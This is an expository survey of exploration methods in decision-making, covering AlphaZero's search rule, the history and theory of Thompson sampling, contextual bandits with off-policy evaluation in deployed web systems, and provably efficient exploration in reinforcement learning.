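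AlphaGo Zero's bonus starts far above the others and ends below them. Like Shah and colleagues' bonus, it grows with a power of t, but it falls much faster as the program tries a move more often, and their theorem does not cover it.

The repaired theorem doesn't rule out slow search on the chain either. Orseau and Munos showed that with a bonus of exactly t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), the number of simulations needed grows doubly exponentially with the chain's length. The two results don't conflict, because Shah and colleagues adjust the constants at each level of the tree, but their guarantee gives little indication of how many simulations a deep search needs in practice.

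### The rule as regularized optimization

A different explanation came in 2020 from Grill, Altché and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They asked what the search's visit counts approximate. Let y be a set of probabilities for the moves at a position. The explanation is that the search approximately maximizes

Σ Q·y − λ·KL(P‖y),

where the sum runs over the moves. The first part rewards moves with high estimated values, and the second penalizes distance from the network's prior. The weight λ is about c/√N, so the prior matters less as simulations accumulate. This belongs to the same family as the KL-regularized policy optimization that trains language models, though with the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual one.

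Increasing y for one move raises the objective at a rate of Q + λ·P/y. If y is the move's share of visits so far, counting one extra visit per move, then λ·P/y equals AlphaZero's bonus, c·P·√N/(1 + n). AlphaZero therefore gives the next simulation to the move for which a larger share would raise the objective fastest.

The exact solution is y = λ·P/(α − Q), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two moves have equal priors and values of 0.6 and 0.4. With c = 1 and about 100 simulations, λ is 0.1 and the moves get probabilities of 81% and 19%. With 10,000 simulations, λ is 0.01 and the probabilities are about 98% and 2%. The penalty KL(P‖y) would be infinite if the worse move's probability were zero, so some exploration always remains.

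Here theory justified a formula that was already in use. AlphaZero's designers chose it without this reasoning, and Grill and colleagues later showed that it solves a sensible problem. Their result takes the estimated values as given, so it does not show that those values are right, and on the chain they are wrong. Their bound on the gap between the visit shares and the exact solution also assumes that the solution stays fixed during the search.

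The explanation also suggested replacing the visit shares with the exact solution, because visit shares are crude when there are few simulations. Five simulations cannot produce a share of 3%, and a newly discovered strong move needs many visits before its share reflects its value. Grill and colleagues made this change, and their version beat the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially when the program had few simulations per move.

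Weichart reversed the procedure. He started from a confidence bound that has no prior, found the regularized problem that it implicitly solves, added the prior to that problem, and derived a new rule. He applied this to UCB-V, a bound that gives smaller bonuses to arms whose payoffs vary little. The resulting rules matched or beat their standard counterparts on small Atari-style games with 64 simulations per move, with no extra computation. The version closest to AlphaZero's rule did better than its counterpart on two games with random events and about equally well on the deterministic ones. The method lets designers draw on decades of bandit research, but UCB-V's guarantee for a single bandit does not extend to the tree.

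Frankston and Howard moved further from the original idea in January 2026. Their program, RMCTS, divides its simulations among moves in proportion to the network's prior, without any confidence bound, and then computes Grill and colleagues' exact solution at every position from the bottom of the tree upward. It wastes some simulations because it ignores results when choosing where to search. But it can send all positions at the same depth to the graphics processor together, whereas AlphaZero's search has to wait for one result before choosing the next simulation. Searching a single Othello position with 2,048 simulations took 14 milliseconds instead of 790.

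The advantage is smaller in training, where AlphaZero's search can also process many games at once. There RMCTS produced networks of equal quality in roughly a third of the time on Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes. These games are much smaller than Go, where adaptive search may help more.

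## Why was Thompson sampling neglected for almost eighty years?

UCB1 handles uncertainty by adding a bonus to each option's average. Thompson sampling, an older method for the same bandit problem, instead chooses at random, picking each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed it in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. Few people used it until about 2010, when internet companies began choosing ads with it. The first strong regret bounds came later.

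### Choosing by the chance of being best

Thompson was concerned about the patients who receive the worse treatment while doctors are still collecting evidence. He suggested giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the probability that it is the better one, or to some function of that probability. He conceded that this was not the best strategy, but expected it to spare many patients the inferior treatment. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (Stangl, Inoue and Irony, 2012), the statistician Don Berry points out that the randomized clinical trial, usually credited to A. Bradford Hill, came only in the late 1940s.

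When each patient either recovers or does not, the modern version of the method starts by assuming that each treatment's recovery rate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After s recoveries and f failures, Bayes' rule gives that rate a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. Its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and it narrows as results accumulate. For each new patient, the program draws one random rate from each treatment's distribution, gives the treatment with the higher draw, and adds the result to that treatment's counts.

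The program never has to calculate the probability that a treatment is the better one. A's draw exceeds B's exactly as often as A is the better treatment according to the two distributions. Three patients might go as follows:

| Patient | Distribution for A | Distribution for B | Chance that A is better | Draws for A and B | Treatment and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.62, 0.35 | A, recovers |
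| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 67% | 0.71, 0.48 | A, does not recover |
| 3 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.44, 0.59 | B, recovers |

The distributions are then Beta(2, 2) for A and Beta(2, 1) for B, and the fourth patient gets A with a probability of 30%.

Thompson sampling's advantage is clearer with more options. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions: one has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. A greedy program, which always picks the action with the best average, would choose the first and probably never learn whether the third is better. A program that sometimes picks at random would waste half its experiments on the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling picks the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second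 almost never.

### Rediscoveries

The bandit problem became famous independently of Thompson's work. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, notes that the mathematician Herbert Robbins formulated it again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work. Researchers had known the problem since the 1940s and thought it very hard. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled a wartime joke that the Allies should drop it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

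Three schools of research developed from the 1970s on. Berry's looked for the best plan for a fixed number of patients, John Gittins's for the best plan when later rewards count for less, and Robbins's for rules that do well in the long run.

Others arrived at Thompson's idea independently. Jeremy Wyatt proved in a 1997 thesis that it converges in bandit problems, Malcolm Strens applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun derived a general version from information theory in 2010.

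Medical statisticians had not entirely forgotten Thompson's paper. Berry and Bert Fristedt listed it in the annotated bibliography of their 1985 book on bandits. When Berry moved to the M. D. Anderson cancer center in 1999, he wanted trials that adapted to their results. The optimal strategies he had studied were hard to understand and involved no randomization, so he chose a modified version of Thompson's procedure.

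### The Yahoo experiments

*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) did the most to revive the method, though it contains no theorem of its own. It compared Thompson sampling with UCB and other rules, mostly on problems like those faced by Yahoo, where Chapelle and Li worked. On simulated bandits with 10 or 100 arms, Thompson sampling's regret grew at close to the lowest rate that Lai and Robbins had proved possible, and it stayed below UCB's. Chapelle and Li used a UCB variant with a tight confidence bound because the version that Auer and colleagues analyzed had larger regret.

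They then simulated a news site with ten articles, where a new article replaced an old one about once every 1,000 visits. Websites usually process clicks in batches, so they varied how often the program learned the results. The regret after a million visits, averaged over 100 runs, was as follows:

| Visits between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
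| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

UCB keeps making essentially the same choice between updates, so one bad choice can waste a whole batch. Thompson sampling instead spreads its choices over every article that might be the best.

The advertising test used real web pages and ads, with an average of 1,364 ads to choose from. Chapelle and Li simulated the clicks, because nobody knows whether a user would have clicked on an ad that the site didn't show. They used a logistic regression model whose weights were learned from real clicks and then perturbed. The competing programs used the same type of model and updated it every hour for four days.

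| Method | Regret in click rate |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, distribution narrowed by half | 3.72% |
| Thompson sampling, unmodified | 3.81% |
| LinUCB, a form of UCB that uses features, best setting | 4.14% |
| Best average plus occasional random choices, best setting | 4.98% |
| Always the best predicted ad | 5.00% |
| Random ads | 31.95% |

Unmodified Thompson sampling beat every tuned competitor, but its lead over LinUCB is less certain than it appears in the table. Chapelle and Li tried three values of LinUCB's exploration constant and the largest did best, so a still larger one might have narrowed the gap. The simulated users also followed the programs' model exactly, which real users do not.

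Only the last test used real clicks. It replayed 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page in which the site had shown articles at random. UCB did well when the program updated every ten minutes, but with hourly updates its click rate dropped and Thompson sampling did significantly better.

### Companies first, proofs later

Microsoft adopted Thompson sampling before these results appeared. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) described adPredictor, which predicted clicks on ads in the Bing search engine. It kept a probability distribution over each weight in its model, which Thompson sampling needs to draw from. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) lists adPredictor as a user of Thompson's idea. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson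 Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) adds Google Analytics and LinkedIn, and by 2017 Twitter, Netflix and Adobe had also used the method.

Until Agrawal and Goyal's paper, theorists had shown only that the regret per round eventually falls to zero. Agrawal and Goyal proved that with two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times (ln(T)/Δ + 1/Δ³). They assumed that each arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1, are independent, have a fixed distribution, and arrive immediately. The method starts from a uniform distribution over each arm's average reward, but the theorem holds whatever the true averages are.

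The proof had to account for the possibility that a good arm with a few unlucky results loses many rounds in a row. UCB does not have this problem because its bonus can only raise an arm's score, whereas a random draw can also lower it. Agrawal and Goyal first let the program play the worse arm 24·ln(T)/Δ² times, which adds at most 24·ln(T)/Δ to the regret. By then the worse arm's distribution is so narrow that the program plays the better arm whenever that arm's draw exceeds roughly the worse arm's true average. If this happens with probability p in each round, the program waits 1/p − 1 rounds on average before it plays the better arm again. Most of the proof shows that these waits add up to little even when p is small at first.

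For Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the first part of the bound alone is 2,210. Playing the worse arm every time would lose only 1,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a run of that length.

In 2012 Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved that with yes-or-no rewards and a uniform prior, Thompson sampling's long-run regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, including the constant.

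Russo and Van Roy asked how much it helps to know something in advance. Their bound covers problems with finitely many actions, each described by d features, where the average reward is a weighted sum of the features:

average regret ≤ √(H·d·T/2).

H is the entropy of the program's initial belief about which action is best. It is zero if the program is certain and ln(K) if all K actions are equally likely. With 1,000 ads, 20 features and 100,000 visits, the bound is about 2,630 if every ad is equally likely to be the best. If earlier data make one ad 90% likely to be the best and the others share the remaining 10%, it falls to about 1,010. Even that is too weak for most advertising, since an ad that 1% of visitors click gets only 1,000 clicks in 100,000 visits. The bound also applies only to an average over problems drawn from the program's initial beliefs, so it gives no guarantee if those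 beliefs are badly wrong.

None of these theorems covers the system that Chapelle and Li tested on ads. That system received feedback hourly, sampled from an approximate distribution, and performed best when it explored less than Thompson's rule prescribes. Theory served here as justification, but for a simpler algorithm than the one in use.

### What the rule optimizes

The proofs show that regret stays low without identifying what the rule is trying to achieve. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, supply an objective. For two arms, let M be the expected reward of a learner who knew which arm was better, and let x be the expected reward of the next choice. They show that Thompson sampling always picks the x that minimizes

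(M − x)² + ν·x.

The first part favors the arm that looks best now, and the second counters that preference in proportion to ν, which measures the remaining uncertainty about which arm is better. The minimum is at M − x = ν/2. After the three patients in the example above, M is 0.733 and ν is 0.233, so the fourth patient's expected recovery rate is 0.617. Giving B for certain would raise it to 0.667, but the program gives up that 0.05 to learn more about A.

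Qu and colleagues derived the best policy for a related goal, minimizing the sum of squared expected regrets over all future rounds. That policy minimizes an expression of the same form with a different ν. In their simulation, with one uncertain arm and one known arm, it had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. Applying one standard improvement step to Thompson sampling closed much of the gap. So Thompson sampling approximates an optimal policy well but, as Thompson had conceded, is not optimal itself.

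### Weighing the explanations

Chapelle and Li suggested that researchers ignored Thompson sampling because it lacked theoretical analysis. This may explain why machine learning researchers in the 2000s preferred UCB1, which was simple and had an explicit regret bound. But it can't explain the neglect before Lai and Robbins introduced regret in its modern sense in 1985, because competing methods had no such bounds then either. Companies also didn't need a bound to adopt the method. Good experimental results prompted theorists to look for bounds, which then helped make Thompson sampling a standard subject of research.

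The computation required may also help explain the neglect. Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, credits advances in Bayesian computation with making Thompson sampling easy to apply to almost any type of reward. Those advances matter for a model with millions of weights, but a trial of two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes needs only two random draws per patient. The optimal designs that statisticians studied instead required far more computation. Jacko reports that in 1964 a researcher used one of the scientific computers of the day to list the optimal choices for just 25 patients.

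The prestige of those optimal designs may have mattered more. In the 1970s Gittins found that when future rewards lose value at a constant rate, the best plan is to compute an index for each arm from that arm's results alone and play the arm with the highest index. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) cites this result as the reason most studies treated Thompson sampling as a mere heuristic. Without discounting, however, Qu and colleagues note that the index can settle on the worse arm for good, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. Gittins's result also came four decades after Thompson's paper, so it can explain only part of the neglect.

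The explanation that best fits the dates is that Thompson sampling had no large application suited to it until the web. Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, argues that the main cost of an experiment for an online service is the business lost by showing people the worse option, not the cost of finding people to test. Thompson sampling reduces that loss. Websites also make many choices and see most results within minutes.

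Thompson designed the method for medicine, which was less suitable. A clinical trial has to produce convincing evidence for regulators as well as treat its patients, and shifting patients toward the apparent winner makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee et al., 2020) describes a 1985 trial that used a different adaptive rule to test a life-support technique for newborns. All eleven babies who got the new treatment survived, and the one baby in the control group died. The controversy over such lopsided evidence largely kept adaptive assignment out of trials for the next 20 years.

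Some of the objections apply to Thompson's rule itself. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 200-patient trials in which, for some recovery rates, the rule had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) lists inflated false-positive rates and biased estimates of the treatment effect as further problems.

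Statisticians therefore usually soften the rule. A common version raises each probability to a power and rescales. With a power of ½, a treatment that is 90% likely to be better goes to 75% of patients instead of 90%. The 2025 paper proposes giving some initial probability to the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good, which keeps the assignment closer to an even split until there is evidence of a difference.

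Versions of the method have been used in important trials, including I-SPY 2 for breast cancer and REMAP-CAP, which tested treatments for pneumonia and later COVID-19. But its main use is still online, in advertising, recommendation and website design. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the case for adaptive assignment must be at least as strong when patients' health is at stake as when advertising revenue is. The comparison leaves out the consequences of a wrong conclusion. A website can correct its mistake the next day, while a trial's result may guide treatment for years.

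## How did contextual bandits and off-policy evaluation get into deployed systems?

In their basic forms, UCB1 and Thompson sampling look for the option that works best on average, but website operators usually want the best option for each visitor. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner first sees a context, such as a reader's age and location and the topics of the available articles. It then picks an article and, as in any bandit problem, sees only the result of that choice.

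Suppose half of a news site's readers are under 40. A story about phones gets clicks from 8% of younger readers and 2% of older ones, and a story about pensions gets clicks from 1% and 7%. An ordinary bandit algorithm learns to show everyone the phone story, which 5% of all readers click on. A policy that shows each group its preferred story gets clicks from 7.5%.

### LinUCB

A site with two kinds of readers could run a separate copy of UCB1 for each. Yahoo described its readers with more than 1,000 features, so most combinations of features would be too rare for a separate copy to learn from. Li, Chu and colleagues instead assumed that an article's expected click rate is a weighted sum of the reader's features, with unknown weights for each article (*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, 2010).

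Their algorithm, LinUCB, keeps a matrix A and a list of numbers b for each article. A starts as the identity matrix and b as zeros. Whenever the site shows the article to a reader with features x, the algorithm adds xxᵀ to A, and if the reader clicks, it adds x to b. The estimated weights are θ = A⁻¹b, and LinUCB shows the article with the highest score:

θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The first part is the predicted click rate. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is small when many similar readers have already seen the article.

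In the two-group example, let x be (1, 0) for younger readers and (0, 1) for older ones. Suppose 99 younger readers have seen the phone story and 8 clicked, while 3 older readers have seen it and none clicked. The diagonal entries of A are then 100 and 4, so the predicted rates are 8/100 and 0/4, and the bonuses are α/10 and α/2. With α = 0.3, the story scores 0.11 for younger readers and 0.15 for older ones, whose bonus is larger because LinUCB has so little data on them.

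According to the theory behind the bonus, α should be about 2.36 for the true click rate to be within the bonus of the estimate with 95% probability. Li and colleagues noted that this could be larger than necessary, and they chose α by trying different values on one day of data.

### The test on Yahoo's front page

In May 2009 Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors to its front page. Li and colleagues reduced each visitor's features to six numbers, five of which measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups. They tuned every method on 4.7 million visits from one day, then tested it on about 36 million visits from a later week.

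The baseline was ε-greedy, which shows a random article a fixed share of the time and otherwise the one with the highest click rate so far. The gains in click rate over this baseline were as follows:

| Method | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| UCB without features | 0% | 9.7% |
| ε-greedy with LinUCB's linear model | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| UCB run separately in five reader groups | 11.6% | 13.3% |
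| LinUCB | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| LinUCB with some weights shared between articles | 8.4% | 20.1% |

With plenty of data, most of the gain came from using features. Even a program given every article's average click rate in advance would have beaten the baseline by only about 1%. ε-greedy with the same linear model came within two percentage points of LinUCB, as did plain UCB run separately on five groups of readers. Confidence bounds mattered much more when data were scarce, as they are for a site with many articles or few readers.

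### A regret proof for another algorithm

Li and colleagues expected an earlier analysis by Peter Auer to carry over to LinUCB. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes a technical obstacle. The standard inequalities require independent rewards, but earlier clicks influence which articles LinUCB shows next, and therefore which rewards enter its later estimates.

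They proved a bound for a modified algorithm, SupLinUCB, which sorts past visits into levels. For each new visit it starts at level 1 and does the following:

1. It computes every article's bonus from the visits stored at the current level, s.
2. If an article's bonus is above 2^(−s), it shows that article and stores the visit at this level.
3. If all the bonuses are at most 1/√T, where T is the total number of visits, it shows the article with the highest score and stores nothing.
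4. Otherwise it drops the articles whose scores are clearly too low and moves to the next level.

Whether a visit enters a level depends on the bonuses at that level, which are computed from features, not from the clicks stored there. The rewards within each level therefore remain independent.

With d features and K articles, SupLinUCB's regret over T visits is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order √(Td·ln³(KT·ln(T)/δ)). No algorithm can do better than order √(Td) on every problem. For a million visits, 20 articles, six features and δ = 5%, the upper bound is about 260,000 clicks even without its constant factor, while a site where 5% of visitors click would get only 50,000 clicks.

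Chu and colleagues thought the original LinUCB was probably good enough in practice. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) lists a later bound for LinUCB itself that grows in proportion to d instead of √d. Neither bound covers the program that ran on Yahoo's data, which used a tuned α and a linear model that was at best approximately right.

### Estimating one policy from another's logs

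Li and colleagues measured those gains without showing LinUCB's choices to anyone. They did this with off-policy evaluation, which uses data logged under one policy to estimate how well another would perform.

Ordinary averages from a log can be badly wrong. Suppose the news site has been showing a phone story to younger readers and a pension story to older ones. In the log, the phone story has a click rate of 8%, but the rate would be 5% if the site showed the story to everyone. More data collected this way would not help, because the site never shows the phone story to older readers.

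If the old policy chooses at random, even with unequal probabilities, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) can correct for the mismatch. The method comes from survey statistics of the 1950s. For each logged visit where the new policy would have made the same choice, IPS divides the reward by the old policy's probability of making that choice. All other visits count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all visits.

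Suppose the old policy showed each reader the phone story with probability 0.8 and the pension story with probability 0.2. The new policy would show the phone story to younger readers and the pension story to older ones.

| Reader | Story shown | Probability | Clicked | New policy's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Phones | 0.8 | Yes | Phones | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Younger | Phones | 0.8 | No | Phones | 0 |
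| Younger | Pensions | 0.2 | No | Phones | 0 |
| Older | Phones | 0.8 | Yes | Pensions | 0 |
| Older | Phones | 0.8 | No | Pensions | 0 |
| Older | Pensions | 0.2 | No | Pensions | 0 |

The estimated click rate is 1.25/6, or about 21%.

This estimate is right on average. If the old policy had probability p of making the new policy's choice for a given reader, and r is the expected reward of that choice, the estimate's expected value is p·(r/p) + (1 − p)·0 = r. This holds whenever p is above zero and correctly recorded, and it requires no model of how readers behave.

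A method that is right on average can still give an inaccurate estimate. If the last reader in the table had clicked, that visit would have counted as 5 and the estimate would have been 104%, which is impossible for a click rate. The smaller the probabilities in the log, the more the estimate depends on a few lucky clicks.

### The doubly robust estimator

The main alternative to IPS is to fit a model of the rewards to the log and average its predictions for the new policy's choices. These estimates vary less, but they are biased if the model is wrong, and the model is most likely to be wrong about choices that the old policy seldom made. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods. For each visit, their estimator starts with the model's prediction for the new policy's choice. If the old policy made the same choice, it adds

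(reward − prediction)/p.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for both the first and third visits in the table. The first visit then counts as 0.3 + 0.7/0.8 = 1.175, and the third counts as 0.3 instead of zero.

The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias is the product of the model's error and the error in the recorded probabilities, averaged over visits. Suppose the true click rate is 5%, the model is off by two percentage points and the recorded probabilities are off by 10%. The model alone is wrong by 2 points, IPS by 0.5 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.2. Dudík and colleagues converted nine public classification data sets into bandit problems. On these, IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, as the theory predicts when the probabilities are known, and the doubly robust one varied less.

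Their variance formula also shows when the improvement is small. If a site chooses among 20 articles at random and 5% of readers click, even a perfect model reduces the variance by only about 5%, because most of the variance comes from the randomness of the clicks. If the reward arrived 80% of the time, a perfect model would reduce the variance by 79%.

### Replay

IPS in this form evaluates a fixed policy, but LinUCB changes as it learns. To evaluate learning algorithms, Li and colleagues used replay, which requires a log of articles chosen uniformly at random. The evaluator steps through the log and runs the algorithm on each visit. If the algorithm picks the article that the site showed, the evaluator updates it with the recorded result. Otherwise the evaluator skips the visit and leaves the algorithm unchanged.

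With K articles, every visit has a 1/K chance of a match, whichever article the algorithm chooses. The matched visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and the algorithm's history has the same distribution as it would have had on live traffic. Chapelle and Li's last test of Thompson sampling also used replay.

The method discards most of the data. With 20 articles, it keeps about two million of 40 million visits. Its guarantee is also weaker for learning algorithms than for fixed policies. An algorithm that commits to one arm based on its first visitor could get every reward in one run and none in the next, so a single run would not reveal its average reward.

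Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) checked replay against live traffic at Yahoo in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For a fixed series of top articles, the replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, for individual articles and for each day. To get this match, they had to count repeated views of an article by the same reader as one.

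Learning algorithms were harder to check, because unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page. Li and colleagues therefore compared the ratio of replayed to live click rates across algorithms. Over 16 days, the ratios for two simple methods rose and fell together with a slope of 1.02, while the slope for a simple method and a personalized one was 1.11. Replay ranked the methods reliably, but a discrepancy of about 11% is almost as large as the 12.5% gain it had measured for LinUCB.

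*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) combines the doubly robust estimator with a form of replay that uses more of the logged data but introduces a small bias that the user can control.

### Microsoft's Decision Service and Personalizer

All these methods except the reward model depend on how a company collects its data. The site must choose partly at random and record the probability of each choice when it makes it. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft team described the Decision Service, a general service built around these requirements. It stores the context, action, reward and probability for every decision.

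Theory gave a strong reason to collect such logs. In an A/B test, a company tries each policy on its own share of visitors, so the data needed grows in proportion to the number of policies. With IPS, one log can evaluate them all, and the data needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. At a 5% failure probability, the formula requires about eight times as much data to evaluate a billion policies as to evaluate one. The bound assumes that the environment stays the same and that the logged actions were randomized as recorded. The company can ensure the second condition because it controls the randomization.

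In early 2016, the Decision Service became the default way to choose news stories for logged-in users on MSN's homepage. A program that learned from clicks picked the story two-thirds of the time, and the service picked one at random from the editors' selection the rest of the time. The team used this ε-greedy rule even though their software included an algorithm with a near-optimal regret bound. The service waited ten minutes for a click before recording a result and updated the program every five minutes.

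In a two-week test against the editors' ordering, clicks rose by more than 25% on one part of the page and by 5.3% on another with ten times the traffic. Complex, a media company, saw a gain of over 30% against its editors. TrackRevenue, which optimizes the landing pages of ads in apps, earned 18% more than it did with an ε-greedy bandit that ignored context. Of the three comparisons, TrackRevenue's is the best evidence that using context helps, because the other two baselines did not learn from clicks.

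A later pilot became Personalizer, a commercial service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A customer's program sent Personalizer a list of options with their features, got one back, and later reported the reward. The service could first learn in the background by imitating the customer's existing system. Microsoft also used it in its own Xbox and Windows businesses.

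Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources in September 2023 and plans to retire the service on October 1, 2026, according to its *Personalizer terminology*. It recommends moving to learning-loop, the open-source version of Personalizer. Microsoft gave no reason in that notice, but it cited a change of strategy with "the onset of the copilot era" when it scheduled a related service, Intelligent Recommendations, to close in March 2026. It didn't mention a problem with the algorithms in either notice.

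### What goes wrong in production

Agarwal and colleagues added errors they had seen in practice to a day of MSN data, trained a policy on the corrupted data, and compared its estimated performance with its performance on clean data from later that day. Without the added errors, the two figures were always within 5% of each other.

| Error | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| Clicks on some articles arrive earlier than on others | 1.3 |
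| Editors override 10% of choices, and the log records the override with the old probability | 3.0 |
| The chosen article leaks into the features | 8.7 |
| 20% of browsing histories change after the decision | 1.2 |
| Readers' demographic data go missing after training | 2.4 |

These errors are all in the records, which the mathematics assumes are correct. The Decision Service dealt with the first two by holding every result for the same length of time and logging each choice before anything could override it.

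Readers and articles also change. A policy trained on one day of MSN data got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that next day's data, and 46% as many the day after that. *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) found that readers' interests shifted in Yahoo's data too, and that an algorithm that detected these shifts beat those that did not. The MSN team reset the program's learning rate every day so recent clicks counted for more.

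Contextual bandits and off-policy evaluation are harder to use when there are many options. If a site shows a random article a third of the time and has 30 to choose from, each unfavored article has a probability of about 1.1%, so one click on it counts as about 90 in the IPS estimate. A shop with a million products could not try them all this way. In *Practical Bandits*, van den Akker, Jeunen and colleagues (2023) report successes mainly where there are few options, such as a fixed set of playlists. For larger catalogs, newer methods use item features to apply what the system has learned about one item to others.

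### Current practice

Van den Akker and colleagues work at Booking.com, ShareChat, Netflix, Amazon and Spotify, and all have used bandit algorithms on large web platforms. They report that companies use off-policy methods much more often than algorithms like LinUCB that learn from live traffic. An algorithm that updates immediately is expensive to run and hard to monitor, whereas engineers can train a policy on logs and check it before release. Models usually update in batches. The logged probabilities of choosing each action are sometimes missing or unreliable, so engineers have to estimate them.

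Theorists are still catching up with the methods engineers prefer. In *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, Levy and Mansour (2026) proved the first optimal high-probability regret bound for a method that improves a policy in small steps while learning a general model of the losses. The proof assumes that contexts come from one fixed distribution and that the model can represent the true loss function.

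Their algorithm was competitive with the best existing ones on a standard benchmark. But it has to recompute all its earlier policies for each new context, so on the millionth visit it would recompute 999,999 policies before choosing an article. The Decision Service made each choice in about 0.2 milliseconds.

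## What became of provably efficient exploration in deep reinforcement learning?

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit problem, a learner may need a long run of correct actions before it sees any reward. Between 1998 and 2008, theorists worked out how to explore such problems efficiently when the number of states is small. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions from images or text, has kept mainly one term from this work, a bonus for situations the learner has rarely encountered.

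Suppose 20 states form a row. In each state, one action moves the learner one step right and the other sends it back to the start. Only a step right from the last state gives a reward. A learner that acts at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to choose "right" 20 times in succession, and each additional state doubles that number. A learner that records where each action leads needs at most 230 steps, even if it tries the wrong action first in every state.

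Random exploration is sometimes faster than this. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) looks for conditions under which random moves try every action in every state soon enough that a simple learner also has a guarantee. The chain meets no such condition.

### Counting the bad steps

The usual standard for efficient exploration, called PAC-MDP, comes from work by Sham Kakade in 2003. It uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A step is bad if following the learner's policy from its current state would collect a total discounted reward more than ε below what the best policy would collect. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

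Strehl and Littman (2008) explain in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that this criterion differs from PAC learning in two ways. It does not limit when the bad steps happen, because a learner may enter some part of its environment for the first time after millions of steps. The learner also need not know when it has found a good policy.

The criterion is lenient about irreversible mistakes because it compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. If a robot drives off a cliff while exploring, the criterion counts a few bad steps before the fall, then compares the robot with the best it could do from the bottom.

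### E3, R-MAX and the square-root bonus

E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998, counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state becomes known once E3 has tried every action there often enough for reliable averages. E3 then makes one plan to collect as much reward as possible within the known states and another to reach an unknown state. If the reward plan is nearly as good as the best policy, E3 follows it. If not, the best policy must get its extra reward by passing through unknown states, so the exploration plan has a fair chance of reaching one. Each such visit adds to the counts, and eventually no reachable state remains unknown.

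R-MAX, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, needs only one plan, which it computes by assuming that any action it has not yet tried m times gives the maximum reward. On the chain, it would head for the farthest state it had reached, because of the high reward it assumes for the untried action there. Rao and Whiteson report that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its exploration within a state is random until it has enough data there.

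Strehl and Littman's algorithm, MBIE-EB, uses its data from the first try. It values action a in state s at

Q(s, a) = average reward + γ·(estimated value of the next state) + β/√n(s, a),

where n(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. This is the optimism of UCB1, with a bonus that shrinks like the uncertainty of an average. Because the value of the next state includes the bonuses beyond it, the learner will cross 19 familiar states to reach one action it has hardly tried.

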